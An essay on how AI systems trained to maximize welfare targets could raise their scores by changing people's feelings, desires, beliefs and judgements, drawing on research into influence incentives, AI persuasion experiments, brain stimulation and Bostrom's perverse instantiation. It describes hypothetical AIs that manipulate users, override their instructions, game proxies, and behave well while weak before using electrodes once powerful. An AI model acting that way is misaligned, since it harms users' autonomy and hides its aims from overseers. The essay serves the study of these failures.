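# How different AI welfare objectives could be met by changing people

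## Theories of welfare and what an AI could be told to maximize

Philosophers since Plato have argued about what makes a life go well for the person living it. The question now matters in practice because some AI developers want their systems to leave users better off. A system can raise a measure of someone's welfare by improving their circumstances or by changing the person, since most such measures depend partly on what the person feels, wants and thinks.

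In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her become healthier and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health produced more satisfaction than continually encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her, ignores her original instruction and ends up supporting a routine of unhealthy eating, which she follows without guilt. Carroll and colleagues stipulate that her satisfaction at the end is genuine, and they ask how to judge that satisfaction if she would have found the outcome horrifying when she gave the instruction.

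The assistant did what its training rewarded, so it had not malfunctioned. The easiest way to make Alice satisfied was to change her. Whether the change made her better off depends on what it means to be better off.

### Three theories of welfare

Welfare, or well-being, is what is good for someone in itself and not merely as a means to something else. Most philosophers, including Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), use the two words as synonyms. Wealth is the usual contrast, because it is valuable only for what it leads to (Happier Lives Institute, *The philosophy of wellbeing*, 2025). What is good for someone can also differ from what is morally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a gift to charity, which may be morally good, and good for those who receive it, but may or may not be good for the giver.

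Derek Parfit sorted theories of welfare into three families in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a broader classification but acknowledges that Parfit's is the standard one.

Hedonism is the view that welfare consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its duration and intensity. The view is appealing because what is good for a person ought to have some connection with what seems good to that person, and pleasure seems good to nearly everyone. It is also hard to see how anything could benefit someone who gets no enjoyment from it. A thoroughgoing hedonist adds that pleasure is good only because it is pleasant. So on Bentham's version, the source of a pleasure makes no difference to its worth. Robert Nozick attacked this point with his experience machine, a device that would supply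 any experiences its user liked in place of a real life.

Desire theories identify welfare with getting what one wants. If someone wants to write a great novel, a convincing hallucination of having done so leaves the desire unfulfilled. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these theories owe their dominance to economics. Pleasures are inside people's heads and are hard to measure and harder to compare between people, whereas choices can be observed, and economists could use them to rank preferences and build a utility function for each individual. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that desire theories have a liberal appeal, because they leave it ultimately up to each person what makes his or her life go well. The simplest version counts only present desires, but a person in a rage may want something that would wreck the rest of his life. Philosophers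 have therefore turned to desires over a whole lifetime, or to the desires that a fully informed person would have. Parfit's formula, "what, throughout his life, would best fulfil his desires", sets no condition on how the person came to have those desires.

Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people beyond any pleasure or satisfied desire they bring. These theories are motivated by cases of people who have what they want and still seem to be missing something. In one case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an orphan who has trained as a monk from the earliest age is offered work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener. He has no conception of either life and chooses to stay. A desire theory might handle his case by counting only what he would want if he were better informed. That does not obviously handle the case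 John Rawls made famous, of a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Defenders of objective lists can also cite Aristotle's argument that people want to do things like write a great novel because they think doing so is good, rather than thinking it good because they want it. Critics reply that the theory is élitist and that somebody has to decide what goes on the list. To partly answer the charge of élitism, some philosophers count an item only if the person also enjoys or wants it.

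Recent proposals for AI tend to list several components of welfare. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes making human flourishing a technical target for AI development. It describes flourishing as spanning physical and mental health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships. It also warns against treating well-being as a single objective to maximize, on the grounds that people should author their own lives.

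### Approval

Developers can also train a system on what people approve of, an approach that has contributed a good deal to most of today's language models. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare candidate responses and indicate which they prefer, and training then makes responses like the preferred ones more likely.

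This procedure does not need a theory of welfare, and approval is not one, because a person can approve of advice that will harm her or dislike advice that would have helped. The closest philosophical view is probably L. W. Sumner's, which bases welfare on people's satisfaction with their own lives and so makes a judgement central. But a rater who picks the better of two replies is judging the replies rather than her own life, and she may not even be the person the system will later advise.

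Approval still belongs beside pleasure, satisfied preferences and objective goods, because developers can collect people's judgements and train on them. Anderson and colleagues note that such labels are cheap to gather and easy to optimize, but they object to where developers rely on them. Approval works well when success is immediately visible, as with working code or a clear explanation. It works much less well when someone asks the system about a relationship or a hard decision, because what that person wants to hear during the conversation often differs from what would serve her over the following year.

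### Theory, target and proxy

People discussing AI and happiness often conflate theories of welfare, welfare targets and proxies. A theory of welfare is an account of what makes a life go well. A welfare target is the quantity that developers build or train an AI to increase, and that they intend to represent how well people's lives go. A proxy is something a system can record, such as a smile, a click or a rating.

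Targets matter so much because of how engineers build AI. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes a "standard model" in which people define the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. A reinforcement learning system, for example, receives a reward function and learns to act in whatever way brings the most expected reward. An optimizer is a system that searches for the actions that most increase its target. It has no access to the reasons people chose that target.

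Turning a theory of welfare into a target for an AI requires a decision. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines a programmer who has chosen happiness as the value to promote and must now find a utility function for it, a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome. The target then needs a measurable proxy, which is difficult to find under every theory because well-being cannot be observed directly. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) writes $R^{\star}$ for a person's true well-being over the course of an interaction and $\widehat{R}^{\star}$ for the system's estimate of it. The system forms this estimate from behaviour, feedback and language, and acts to improve well-being as estimated. Theories that list objective goods have the same difficulty. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) acknowledges that scientists cannot directly observe a person's interests, though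 researchers can gather data on what people believe contributes to their well-being.

| Target | Theory that would support it | Proxies that a system can record |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Hedonism | Smiles, reported mood |
| Satisfied preferences | Desire theories | Clicks, purchases, stated wishes |
| Approval | None | Ratings, comparisons between replies |
| Objective goods | Objective list theories | Health records, test scores, time spent with friends |

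Some designs deliberately separate the target from the proxy. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes a machine whose only objective is to realize human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are and uses human behaviour as evidence, so preferences are the target and behaviour is the proxy. The design does not settle whether welfare consists in satisfied preferences. Other systems treat the proxy as the target by default. Carroll and colleagues observe that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning generally take engagement, such as clicks, as the reward itself. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), when a proxy becomes the core objective, the usual result is that the optimizer maximizes the proxy and no longer the value behind it.

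The same work retells a reply to Bill Hibbard, who in 2002 proposed programming a future superintelligent AI to maximize human happiness. According to the reply, the AI might notice that happy people tend to smile, and measure its success by counting smiling faces. An article published by the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, recounts how Bostrom took this idea through several steps. An AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses their faces into smiles. If the programmers rule out direct interference with facial muscles, the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. If they specify happiness instead of smiles, it implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains and leaves the current on.

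The first and last of those outcomes are bad for different reasons. Paralysing faces raises the proxy without making people happier, so a better measurement would expose the failure. The electrodes, if they work, raise the target itself, because people feel bliss, and a more accurate measurement would confirm it. Anyone who objects to the electrodes therefore has to object to the means, the choice of target or the theory behind it.

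Even if hedonism is true and welfare is nothing but pleasure, telling an AI to maximize pleasure could be dangerous. Hedonists themselves concede that pleasure is a poor aim even in one's own life, because a person who keeps trying to maximize it cannot become absorbed in the books and games that provide it. She risks only a dull evening and can change course, but an AI that acts on millions of brains may give people no such chance. If its programmers define pleasure slightly wrongly, the AI will put all those brains in the wrong state. Hedonism also doesn't imply that anyone may implant electrodes in a person who has refused them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory of well-being "in itself has no direct moral implications", and someone can hold a very demanding view of what is good for people while strictly opposing paternalistic interference. A hedonist can consistently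 accept electrodes that deliver exactly the right state to people who asked for them, but that position assumes far more than the truth of hedonism.

### Reshaping

Reshaping means raising a welfare target by altering a person's feelings, desires, beliefs, judgements or abilities instead of helping them as they are. Alice's assistant changes her feelings when it calms her worries. It would change her desires if it got her to want fast food wholeheartedly, and her beliefs if it persuaded her that diet has little to do with her illness. If its score came from her ratings, it could change her judgement of what a good assistant does. Abilities matter most when the target is a list of goods. An AI scored on people's achievements has a reason to change what they can do, whether by coaching or by drugs.

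Carroll and colleagues formalize most of this. They write the value of a step as $R_\theta(s, a, s')$, where $s$ is the state of the world, $a$ is the AI's action and $s'$ is the state that follows. The subscript $\theta$ is the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they evaluate what happens. The same event can therefore score differently for the same person at different times. Since the AI's action can change $\theta$ as well as $s$, a higher score may come from a better world or from a person who is easier to please. Abilities fall under $\theta$ only where they affect a person's evaluations, so reshaping is a broader notion than changing $\theta$. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that a system that persuades and personalizes while it serves can become very good at satisfying wants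 that it helped to create, and that choices then stop being independent evidence of welfare.

Reshaping people is sometimes acceptable. Teachers change what their pupils believe and can do, and therapists change how their clients feel and think, usually because the clients asked them to. Anderson and colleagues draw on the example of trained therapists and good mentors, whom people trust partly because they will question a client's story or withhold praise for an idea. Their proposal is an opt-in mode in which users could choose, for instance, a coach that challenges them, and could still overrule it. Laukkonen and colleagues likewise distinguish guidance that a person has authorized to serve her own higher-order goals from goals that others define or enforce on her behalf.

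Consent is enough to judge the easy cases, but it cannot be the only test of acceptable influence, because an AI may alter the judgement a person uses to consent. Banning all change would also do harm, as another case from Carroll and colleagues illustrates. Charlie uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot's developers learn his initial preferences and train it to satisfy them over the long run. The chatbot is then likely to encourage those patterns, even if Charlie was bound to question them later.

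## When changing the person is cheaper than changing the world

Ana wants to play the violin well and to be reconciled with her brother. An AI has the job of making her better off, and it can help her, alter her or do nothing. The numbers here are invented. Doing nothing scores 0. Helping her means finding her a teacher, keeping her practising and arranging a meeting with her brother. This scores 8 under every welfare target, because it leaves her happier, gives her more of what she wants, makes her pleased with the AI, and adds a skill and a relationship that would be on most lists of objective goods. It also takes 10 units of effort. For each target, there is one way of altering her that scores 10, slightly more than help, because the lessons could go badly or her brother could refuse to talk. The AI picks the option with the highest score after subtracting half the effort.

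| What the AI does | Target that rewards it | Score | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helps Ana | All four | 8 | 10 | 3 |
| Raises her mood directly | Pleasure | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Replaces her desires with easier ones | Satisfied preferences | 10 | 3 | 8.5 |
| Wins her approval | Approval | 10 | 1 | 9.5 |
| Installs traits from the list | Objective goods | 10 | 4 | 8 |

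Under every target, the alteration nets far more than help. An alteration that costs $c$ nets $10 - c/2$, so it nets less than help only if it costs more than 14, which is more than help costs. The alterations would still net more than help without their higher scores. If raising Ana's mood scored only 8, the same as help, it would still net 7.

The order of the four alterations is not evidence about which target is safest. Winning approval ranks first only because the example assumes it takes the least effort, and anyone who thinks desires are easier to change than judgements can swap the numbers. The example does show that this kind of objective gives no special weight to helping Ana, so an optimizer will help her when that meets the objective with less effort than changing her would.

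Changing Ana may often be easier than helping her. Her brother makes his own decisions and the violin takes years to learn, whereas a system that talks to her every day always has a chance to affect her mood and opinions. But this is a guess, and the relative difficulty will vary from case to case.

The example also leaves out time. Suppose the AI replaces Ana's desire to play the violin with a desire to listen to the radio. Afterwards she has what she wants, so the outcome scores a 10 on the target. Before the change, she might have given the same outcome a 0. The AI's incentive to change her depends on which of these scores it counts. To study that incentive, researchers need a model in which people's evaluations can change.

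### A model in which preferences change

Engineers usually describe a learning system's task as a Markov decision process. A transition function gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to each possible next state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s, a, s')$ assigns a number to each step. The goal is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total of these numbers. The reward function stays the same throughout, so a system trained this way on someone's preferences treats them as fixed.

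Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption by letting the reward function $R_\theta$ vary with the person's cognitive state $\theta$. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, is a tuple

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

where $S$, $\Theta$ and $A$ are the sets of possible world states, cognitive states and actions. The transition function becomes $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, which gives the probabilities for the person's next cognitive state along with the next state of the world.

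"Total reward" is now ambiguous, because somebody has to choose which cognitive state evaluates each step. Recommender systems that learn from clicks make this choice by default. A click comes from the user as he is at that moment, so the system maximizes what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward:

$$U_{\mathrm{RT}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps over which the system adds up reward. A designer could instead score every step by the preferences the person started with, the ones they ended up with, or some set the designer considers correct.

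Claiming that an AI influenced someone requires a comparison. The model compares each policy with a no-action baseline, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which the AI never does anything. Let $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$ be the sequence of cognitive states that the person passes through. An objective creates an influence incentive if, for every policy $\pi^*$ that is optimal under it,

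$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi^*) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Every policy that scores highest on the objective makes the person's evaluations develop differently than they would have without the AI.

This definition deliberately covers side effects as well as influence that the system exploits to raise its score. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an objective that rewards an AI only for behaving randomly. If random behaviour happens to change people, the objective creates an influence incentive, even though the change earns the AI nothing. The definition also applies whether the influence is good or bad. Learning the violin would probably change what Ana enjoys and cares about, so an objective that led the AI to give her lessons could create an influence incentive too. *Constructive Alignment*, which discusses the same model, goes further and holds that influence on preferences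 is unavoidable and not bad.

The baseline can be hard to define in practice. A news feed has to show something, so it has no obvious inactive option. Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the inactive option in one of their examples and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob and the conspiracy content

The paper's simplest case concerns Bob, who starts with no interest in conspiracy theories. At each step, the AI can expose him to conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to his natural state. Bob's reward for each step depends on his state at the time.

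| Bob's current state | AI shows conspiracy content | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | 10 |
| Influenced | 100 | −100 |

An AI that maximizes real-time reward over a single step leaves Bob alone, because doing so gives a reward of 10 and influencing him gives −100. Over two steps, influencing him gives −100 and then 100, for a total of 0, while leaving him alone gives 20. Over three steps, influencing him gives the higher total, 100 against 30, and the gap grows with each further step. Over ten steps, the totals are 800 for influencing him and 100 for leaving him alone.

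Bob's objection counts for only one step. His natural self wants the AI never to show him this content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while his influenced self wants the AI always to show it, even if he recovers. No policy is best by both standards, and Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous.

A defender of real-time reward could reply that the numbers are wrong. If conversion would be so bad for Bob, his first −100 should be a much larger penalty, and it should grow with the number of steps he'll spend as a conspiracy theorist. But the influenced Bob could then raise his own figures to protect his way of life, and the two could keep raising them in response to each other without reaching a stable end. The sum also assumes that 100 points from one version of Bob are worth the same as 100 points from the other. Philosophers and economists dispute that assumption,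 and someone who rejects it has no reason to accept the total.

Different numbers may not resolve the question, because the same table also describes a case in which many people would welcome the influence. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want, or leave her where she is. Once nudged, she feels energetic, is glad of the nudge, and wants the AI to nudge her even when she is tired. The states, actions and rewards match Bob's exactly. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure of a case may not reveal whether the influence is desirable. Any reason why Diana's trainer is more acceptable than Bob's feed must come from facts the table leaves out.

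An AI can influence people without persuading them, as another of their examples shows. A robot and a person play a cooking game together, and the person comes to enjoy whichever task she does more often. At first she enjoys only delivering finished soups. But each soup takes three onions, so she would get more enjoyment out of every dish if she enjoyed delivering onions. A robot that maximizes her real-time reward therefore has an incentive to block her way to the plates until she gives up, carries onions instead, and learns to like it.

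### When influence is bound to pay

Theorem 1 in the same paper gives a general condition under which real-time reward creates an influence incentive, so the incentive isn't specific to the numbers in Bob's case. The theorem applies to a deterministic DR-MDP with finitely many states and actions. The person starts with one of two possible reward functions, and the AI can reach a situation in which a particular action permanently switches the person to the other.

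Let $\bar{r}_{\text{new}}$ be the long-run average reward per step that some policy earns once the person has changed, and let $\bar{r}_{\text{old}}$ be the best long-run average that any policy can earn without changing the person. If

$$\bar{r}_{\text{new}} - \bar{r}_{\text{old}} > \epsilon$$

for some positive $\epsilon$, then for every sufficiently long horizon, all the policies that maximize real-time reward change the person.

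The proof compares a one-time loss with a recurring gain. Reaching the right situation and overcoming the person's initial dislike takes a fixed number of steps and loses a fixed amount of reward. Once the horizon $H$ is long enough, the advantage of influence adds up to more than $\epsilon H$, which grows without limit as $H$ increases. So no fixed loss can deter the AI when $H$ is large enough, however much the person hates the change while it is happening.

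Bob recovers whenever the AI stops influencing him, so the theorem doesn't cover him and his case needs the direct calculation above. If the change in him were permanent, the theorem's condition would hold easily, because the influenced Bob can yield 100 a step and the natural Bob yields at most 10.

Ana's position gets worse if her scores recur every year while the AI incurs each cost only once. Over $H$ years, helping her nets $8H - 5$ and altering her nets $10H - c/2$, so altering her nets more whenever its cost $c$ is below $10 + 4H$. This threshold is 14 for one year, as before, and 50 for ten years, which is five times the cost of helping her.

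These results depend on strong assumptions. The model treats people's reward functions, and how they change, as known, and real people have more than two reward functions. Carroll and colleagues present their examples as proofs that certain failures can exist, which is weaker than claiming that deployed systems commonly fail in these ways. The theorem also requires that the changed person be easier to please in the long run. If a change makes people harder to please, optimizing over a long horizon can discourage it.

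### Short and long horizons

If a long horizon gives a system an incentive to influence people, an obvious remedy is to shorten the horizon. A fully myopic system has a horizon of one step. At each step it maximizes only $R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, the person's evaluation of what is happening now, and ignores how its action will affect later evaluations.

Shortening the horizon removes some kinds of influence. If manipulating someone takes twenty steps, a system trained over ten steps can never complete the manipulation, so it never learns that manipulation works. The same limit rules out teaching that person a difficult subject over twenty steps. A shorter horizon can also leave a feasible manipulation with a net loss, as with Bob, because the system takes the initial loss and the episode ends before the gains arrive.

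But a system with a short horizon can also overlook later losses caused by its influence. Suppose a feed chooses at each step between news and clickbait. Clickbait gets more engagement now, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, so he engages less later. A myopic system ignores that loss and picks clickbait. A system with a longer horizon shows him news, at least until the final step, when there is no future engagement to lose and clickbait becomes the best choice again. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that its tests were successful.

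Lengthening the horizon may lead to worse behavior. The same authors describe a hypothetical recommender that gives up clickbait when its horizon grows, but then learns to addict users, a strategy that takes too many steps for a myopic system to find. Whether real recommenders find such harmful long-term strategies is an open empirical question.

Some kinds of influence are worthwhile for an AI only at intermediate horizons. In one constructed example, leaving the person alone earns 1 point a step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and earns 9 in the third, after which the reward falls by a point each step, eventually dropping below zero. The AI does better to influence the person if its horizon is six to fifteen steps, and better to leave the person alone if it is shorter or longer. A developer who tested this system at horizons of five and twenty steps would find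 no incentive to influence at either, and could wrongly conclude that the horizons in between were safe.

Myopia has other weaknesses as a safeguard. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI meets him, a myopic system keeps showing him conspiracy content because that is what he rewards. Myopia also protects people only if the system scores each step by the person's state before the action. If it uses the person's judgement after the action, a single step is enough to make converting Bob optimal. And a developer who wants an AI to help Ana learn the violin can't use a system that looks only one step ahead, because early lessons are mostly unpleasant. Carroll and colleagues add that it is often hard to tell whether a system is myopic.

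### How far AI can already change people

All these models assume that the AI has some way of changing people. The best evidence on how well present systems can do so comes from experiments on persuasion.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a stance on a UK policy issue from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A comparison group talked to an AI about something neutral. In the first two experiments, AI moved attitudes about 14 points more than the neutral conversation did. Elite debaters, including world championship competitors, moved attitudes 6 points less than AI did, even though they had chosen their issues, researched them in advance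 and could win cash bonuses. Professional canvassers also trailed AI by about 6 points. After coaching that included practice against the AI that had beaten them, debaters still trailed by about 4 points.

AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote messages of almost 300 words almost instantly, while debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When limited to roughly human length and speed, AI did no better than the coached debaters. This limit cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12, and across the experimental conditions the number of claims correlated closely with the size of the effect. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly couldn't tell when their partner was getting facts wrong. An optimizer that benefits from changing beliefs could therefore use false claims and meet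 little resistance from its audience.

AI also changed what people did. In the fourth experiment, participants had a conversation and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

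Most of this wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months later. Among those who replied, AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The team also found no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the original conversation. They hadn't preregistered this follow-up, but it covers a much longer period than earlier studies of AI persuasion, which stopped at one or two months.

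Two smaller studies looked at moral judgement, which is closer to people's values than their views on a policy are. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. One version argued from inviolable rules and the other from consequences. People shifted towards the principles of whichever version they talked to, and they still differed from their starting point two weeks later. Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight, but the gap between the two groups shrank from 0.90 standard deviations to 0.53 in rule-based thinking and from 0.98 to 0.73 in consequence-based thinking. The follow-up also reused the dilemmas that participants had already discussed, so some participants may have remembered their earlier answers.

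Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults to rate how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency if a participant's rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. Among the 47 who returned two weeks later, the average rating of acts for which the chatbot had urged leniency fell from 7.5 to 6.8. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, which suggests that they hadn't noticed the attempt to influence them. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme first ratings tend to drift there anyway, but Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this explanation. Their claim that the effect grew over the two weeks is weak, because ratings right after the conversation and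 at the follow-up didn't differ significantly.

People might welcome some of these changes. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) describes a 400-person experiment in which guided conversations with an AI moderately increased intellectual humility, with no detectable decline after 14 days.

Two weeks is too short to show a lasting change in values. None of these experiments followed people for years or tested whether they came to want different things from their lives, as Ana would if the AI replaced her desires. Researchers also told the AI systems what to argue for, or designed the conversations to produce a particular change. The results show that AI systems can influence people, but not that a system trained to improve welfare would discover and use these methods.

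There is much less evidence about repeated contact. *Talk2AI* (2026) notes that studies of persuasion often measure attitudes right after a single exposure, and it offers a dataset in which people discussed one topic with the same AI model over four weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects. An AI that someone consults every day may not need to change that person permanently. Bob returns to his natural state as soon as the influence stops, but the AI in his case still does best by renewing that influence at every step.

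## Pleasure targets and induced happiness

Pleasure induction means producing good feelings directly, without the events or activities that normally cause them. Feelings depend on the brain, so an AI that maximizes pleasure might be able to improve them with an electrode or a drug, without changing a person's opinions or circumstances. What pleasure induction involves depends on what pleasure is, which philosophers disagree about.

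### A feeling or an attitude

Some philosophers hold that pleasure is a felt quality. On this view, drinking a milkshake and winning at chess are both pleasant because they share a feeling. Critics reply that the two experiences are so different that they can find no such feeling. A defender can say that pleasantness resembles vividness, which a red and a green can share without having any colour in common.

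Others hold that pleasure is an attitude. On this view, if two people taste the same chocolate and only one enjoys it, that is because only one has a favourable attitude to the taste. In *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004), Fred Feldman defends a form of hedonism based on this kind of pleasure. He thinks a mother can take pleasure in the fact that her son has passed an exam even if she feels no pleasant sensation.

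If pleasure is a felt quality, an AI can produce it by stimulating the brain or supplying drugs. It could also raise the person's baseline, the mood people tend to return to after good and bad events. Psychologists call this tendency the hedonic treadmill. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce looks forward to people who recalibrate the treadmill genetically and enjoy "gradients of lifelong bliss". They would still have better and worse days, but all of them would be good. *Wirehead Hedonism* dismisses drugs and electrodes as stopgaps compared with genetically built-in well-being.

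If pleasure is an attitude, it has to be directed at something, but the AI can make a person ready to enjoy anything. Ana, who wants to play the violin well, could come to love playing it badly, or sitting in a waiting room.

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) show that what an AI would do to maximize pleasure depends heavily on how its programmers define pleasure. They begin with a view from neuroscience that sensations are not pleasant in themselves, and that small regions of the brain add a "pleasure gloss" to them. A very powerful AI with this definition could apply the strongest possible gloss to every human sensation. It could also rebuild people's brains so that they got maximum pleasure from one easily supplied experience, such as lying motionless on the ground. If the programmers instead defined pleasure as any reward signal in a brain or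 a computer, people would be an inefficient means of producing it, and the AI might fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny digital minds, each running its signal as high as it could go. Muehlhauser and Helm assume technology that nobody has, and they offer these cases to test intuitions about pleasure, not as predictions.

### What brain stimulation has shown

The idea that brains have a pleasure button goes back to a chance observation in the 1950s. The National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999) recounts how Olds, a psychologist, put a rat with an electrode in its brain into an open field and gave it quarter-second bursts of current. The rat kept returning to the place where it had last received one. Olds and his colleague Peter Milner then let rats trigger the current themselves, which they reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*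 (1954). Olds later wrote that a rat in a box stepped on a pedal that did nothing about 25 times in the first hour, and about five times an hour or less after that. When the pedal delivered current, the rate rose to 200 or more an hour. According to *Dopamine and Beyond*, rats will choose this stimulation over food and water.

The rats' persistence was not necessarily a sign of pleasure, although researchers first took it as one. *Seeking motivation and reward* points out that the same kinds of stimulation also make animals move forward, sniff, and work harder for other rewards. Animals do these things when they are looking for something, whether or not they are enjoying themselves.

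Kent Berridge, a psychologist, separated the two possibilities by studying dopamine, a chemical messenger that most researchers in the 1980s believed produced pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, a review by researchers who once shared that belief, explains why it fitted addiction badly. Repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more sensitive. If dopamine caused pleasure, addicts should enjoy each dose more and be able to take less, which nobody thinks happens. Berridge needed a measure of pleasure that did not depend on how hard an animal worked, so he used the faces rats make when they taste something. They lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter liquids. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine no longer wanted or sought food, but they still licked their lips when sugar reached their mouths, which showed that they liked it.

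Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, attribute wanting to a large, widely distributed brain system and liking to a smaller set of "hedonic hotspots". *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* calls the liking circuit functionally fragile and suggests that this may be why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires. So stimulating a brain without knowing exactly where to aim seems more likely to produce craving than enjoyment.

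The best-known human case is consistent with that. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist, implanted electrodes in patients and reported that people in near-catatonic despair smiled and even giggled when he turned on the current. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* adds that their symptoms returned when he turned it off. Heath gave some patients buttons so they could stimulate themselves. One of them, a 24-year-old man known as B-19, pressed his about 1,500 times in three hours and protested when the session ended. Heath was trying to relieve B-19's depression and also to change his desires, by ridding him of his attraction to men.

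Heath reported that the stimulation gave B-19 feelings of pleasure and warmth. But the BBC's *The science of addiction* says that B-19 expressed no delight in the sensations, and that Heath wondered whether he was simply bad at describing his feelings. According to Gizmodo, Berridge reviewed the records in 2004 and doubted that B-19 had enjoyed the stimulation much. Berridge also examined the case of a woman who stimulated herself compulsively and said it felt good but also made her feel guilty and anxious. *The Neuroscience of Pleasure* interprets the transcripts of such sessions mostly as evidence of wanting, but notes a few exceptions in which patients did seem to like the stimulation.

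Deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that deliver continuous current, is an experimental treatment for severe depression. In 2005 Helen Mayberg and colleagues reported that four of six patients whom other treatments had failed were in sustained remission after six months. But in a larger trial, Paul Holtzheimer and colleagues (2017) implanted electrodes in 90 patients, left the current off in a third of them, and found that after six months 20% of those receiving current had responded, compared with 17% of the others. Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins (2012) describe a more troubling success, in which a man being treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety reported feeling happier as his doctors raised the voltage, and later asked for a higher voltage than his treatment required.

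This evidence shows that direct stimulation can produce very strong motivation and can sometimes improve mood. It doesn't show that anyone can produce intense, lasting pleasure cheaply. Relieving depression is also different from giving a healthy person permanent bliss, which few researchers have tried to do. But the evidence gives no reason to think that lasting pleasure is impossible. The hotspots can amplify liking, and the obstacles are that they are small and poorly understood. A much more capable AI might overcome both.

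### Forced smiles and bliss

Bostrom calls outcomes like his paralysed smiles and implanted electrodes "perverse instantiation", meaning that the AI achieves exactly what its goal specifies in a way its programmers did not intend. In a passage quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Nick Bostrom*, he says the smile-maximizing AI might make its users smile by doing useful or amusing things while it is weak, and turn to electrodes only when it is powerful enough to take control. In terms of Ana's scores and costs, helping is the best option until alteration becomes feasible. Years of good behaviour might therefore show only that the AI had no easier way to make people smile.

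*Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, argues that an intelligent system would understand that its programmers did not want frozen faces, but that its goal is to make people smile, not to do what its programmers meant. What they meant is also hard to specify in code. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, quotes Bostrom's observation that a definition of happiness in code ultimately has to be written in terms of mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers.

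Petersen is more optimistic than Bostrom about where this leads. Since nobody can program a complex goal in full, he argues, a superintelligence would have to learn its goals by reasoning about how they fit with its other beliefs, and such reasoning could lead it towards ethics. This offers more protection against an AI that induces smiles than against one that induces bliss, because anyone who thinks carefully about happiness will reject the idea that it consists in the position of facial muscles, but many careful thinkers have concluded that it is pleasure.

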